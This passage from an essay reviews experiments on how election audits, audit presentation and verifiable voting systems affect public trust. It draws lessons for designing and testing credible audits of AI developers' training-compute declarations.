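Election researchers have asked more directly which features of an audit people care about. Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,000 Americans for *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* In one experiment, everyone read that a Democrat had won a presidential election. Some also read that an audit had confirmed the result, and some of those were told that the audit's count differed from the original by 0.02 or 1 per cent.

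Hearing that an audit had taken place made no difference to people's confidence. Giving either figure made people slightly more confident that the candidate with the most votes had won, but did not significantly raise their confidence that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as voters intended. What people read explained only 0.6 per cent of the variation in their confidence about the winner. The two significant results came from nine comparisons and only just passed the usual statistical test, so they are weak evidence.

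In a second experiment, participants compared pairs of imaginary counties and chose the one whose election they thought was more reliable. Posting the audit's results publicly helped a county most, and withholding them from the public hurt it most. People also preferred audits that covered 10 per cent of the votes to those that covered 1 per cent. The number of discrepancies the audit found (0, 10 or 100) made no consistent difference.

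The preference for bigger samples is a problem for risk-limiting audits. A sample of 65 ballots out of 100,000 is less than 0.1 per cent, but it can be better evidence than a much larger sample in a closer race. Officials who only wanted to reassure people might audit a fixed 10 per cent of ballots, even where the money would be better spent protecting the ballots.

The way an audit is presented may also affect trust. *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* describes an experiment in which some people saw a graphic about a real audit and others saw one about recycling. The audit graphics increased confidence in the elections of the place they described, whether they showed the process, the results or both. Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026), in *Election Transparency*, surveyed 2,439 Florida voters. Some saw their own county's audit report, some saw an interactive website with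 audit results and ballot images from Leon County, and a control group saw neither. Case and colleagues conclude that seeing an audit can raise confidence and that the interactive format is promising, but they helped build the website. The website also differed from the reports in content and often in the county it covered, so the format may not explain the difference in confidence.

None of these studies compared a public count with a private one, or a ranked ballot with a simple one, so they can't show whether Oakland's complicated counting rules lowered trust before the mistake became known.

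### When the respondent's side loses

The losing side is the hardest for an audit to convince. Jaffe and colleagues found that when a Republican won a hypothetical election, Republicans trusted the election more and Democrats trusted it less. These reactions cancelled out in the full sample, so the winner's party seemed to have no effect on trust.

Most features of the audits affected Republicans and Democrats similarly. The main exception was who conducted the audit. Republicans and independents preferred an outside contractor, while Democrats trusted contractors less. Jaffe and colleagues attribute this to recent events in Arizona and Wisconsin, where Republican politicians had hired outsiders to review the 2020 election. So an independent auditor may not reassure people who distrust whoever hired it. OpenAI's critics could likewise distrust an evaluator the company chose, even if its work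 was good.

However, the results for each party combine elections that its candidate won and lost, so they don't show that publishing an audit reassures Republicans after a Democrat wins. The losses were also hypothetical, and participants gave up nothing by saying they were confident. When Donald Trump and his allies rejected Georgia's hand tally in 2020, the presidency was at stake.

Other studies also provide little evidence on whether people trust a result after losing. Cao and Athey (2024) raised several measures of voters' trust by 4 to 6 percentage points, but before the midterm elections, when nobody had yet lost. Case and colleagues questioned people who had voted in Florida in 2024. Trump won the state, so most of its Republicans were judging an election they had won. UC San Diego's *Election Officials Can Boost Voter Trust in Delayed Results with Early Communication* reports that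 a brief official message helped to maintain trust among 10,000 Americans when results were late, but waiting for a result is easier to accept than losing.

Of the participants in these experiments, Kizilcec's students were the most like people who lose out from a real decision, because their grades counted towards a certificate. Their responses suggest that a short explanation can help people accept bad news, but a disappointing essay grade is very different from losing an election or having to stop a training run.

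### Most people couldn't check their own votes

Some voting systems let a voter confirm afterwards that her vote reached the count, without revealing how she voted. In *Usability of Voter Verifiable, End-to-end Voting Systems* (2014), Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues asked 37 people in Houston to try three such systems. Helios runs on a website. With Prêt à Voter, voters mark a paper ballot, tear off and shred the list of candidates, and scan the rest. With Scantegrity II, a special pen reveals a code beside each choice, and voters copy the codes to look up later.

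The participants successfully cast only 58 per cent of their ballots, although many of those who failed thought they had voted. Many other voting systems had scored 100 per cent in the same laboratory. In *From Error to Error*, Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues reviewed the sessions and report that people failed to check their votes 53 per cent of the time, most often because they hadn't cast a ballot. With the two paper systems, the usual mistake was forgetting to scan the ballot. The participants knew beforehand that they would have to check their votes, so ordinary voters might check even less often.

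In principle, a few successful checks can expose large-scale fraud. If a machine altered 100 votes and each of those voters had a 5 per cent chance of checking, the chance that nobody would notice would be 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. But a voter's complaint is only useful if officials can distinguish it from an honest mistake. Nine people tried to copy all 27 of their Scantegrity codes, and only one got them all right. If many voters miscopied their codes, officials would receive many false alarms and might dismiss the real ones.

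Better design can probably fix much of this. Acemyan and colleagues expected that designers could remove the errors they had seen. In 2022 the same four researchers described another verifiable system as "empirically proven to be easy to use" in the subtitle of their paper *Summative Usability Assessments of STAR-Vote*. Voters don't need to understand the cryptography to carry out their part of the check.

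### How to test a compute audit

None of these experiments varied the complexity of an AI compute audit, so the idea that outsiders would more readily accept a simpler one is a guess. It is based on studies of other procedures, and their results are mixed.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether people trust procedures they understand. They could invent a company that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. Some participants would see one multiplication, and others would see a full account of what the company had counted and left out. Half of each group would get a file that also contained a sign of trouble, such as a cloud bill for far more chips than the declared run needed.

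The most important measure is the gap between how often people accept the sound audit and how often they accept the faulty one. Suppose that after the short explanation, 80 per cent of people accept the sound audit and 70 per cent accept the faulty one, while after the long explanation the figures are 65 and 30. The short explanation would score higher in a survey of trust, but people who read the long one would be much better at telling the audits apart. Most outsiders would rely on someone else to check a real audit, so a third group could send the file to one of several experts with different employers and track records. This would show whether people can pick a good expert.

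The public's answers would reveal little about rival governments. A government has engineers who can study a complicated method, and it may reject an audit it privately believes because accepting it would be against its interests. An exercise like the one between Torland and Luvania would be a better test if the hosts really tried to cheat. The organisers could pay the host team for every false declaration the inspectors missed, and run the exercise with both simple and complicated equipment. They could then compare the inspectors' confidence with the number of false declarations missed.
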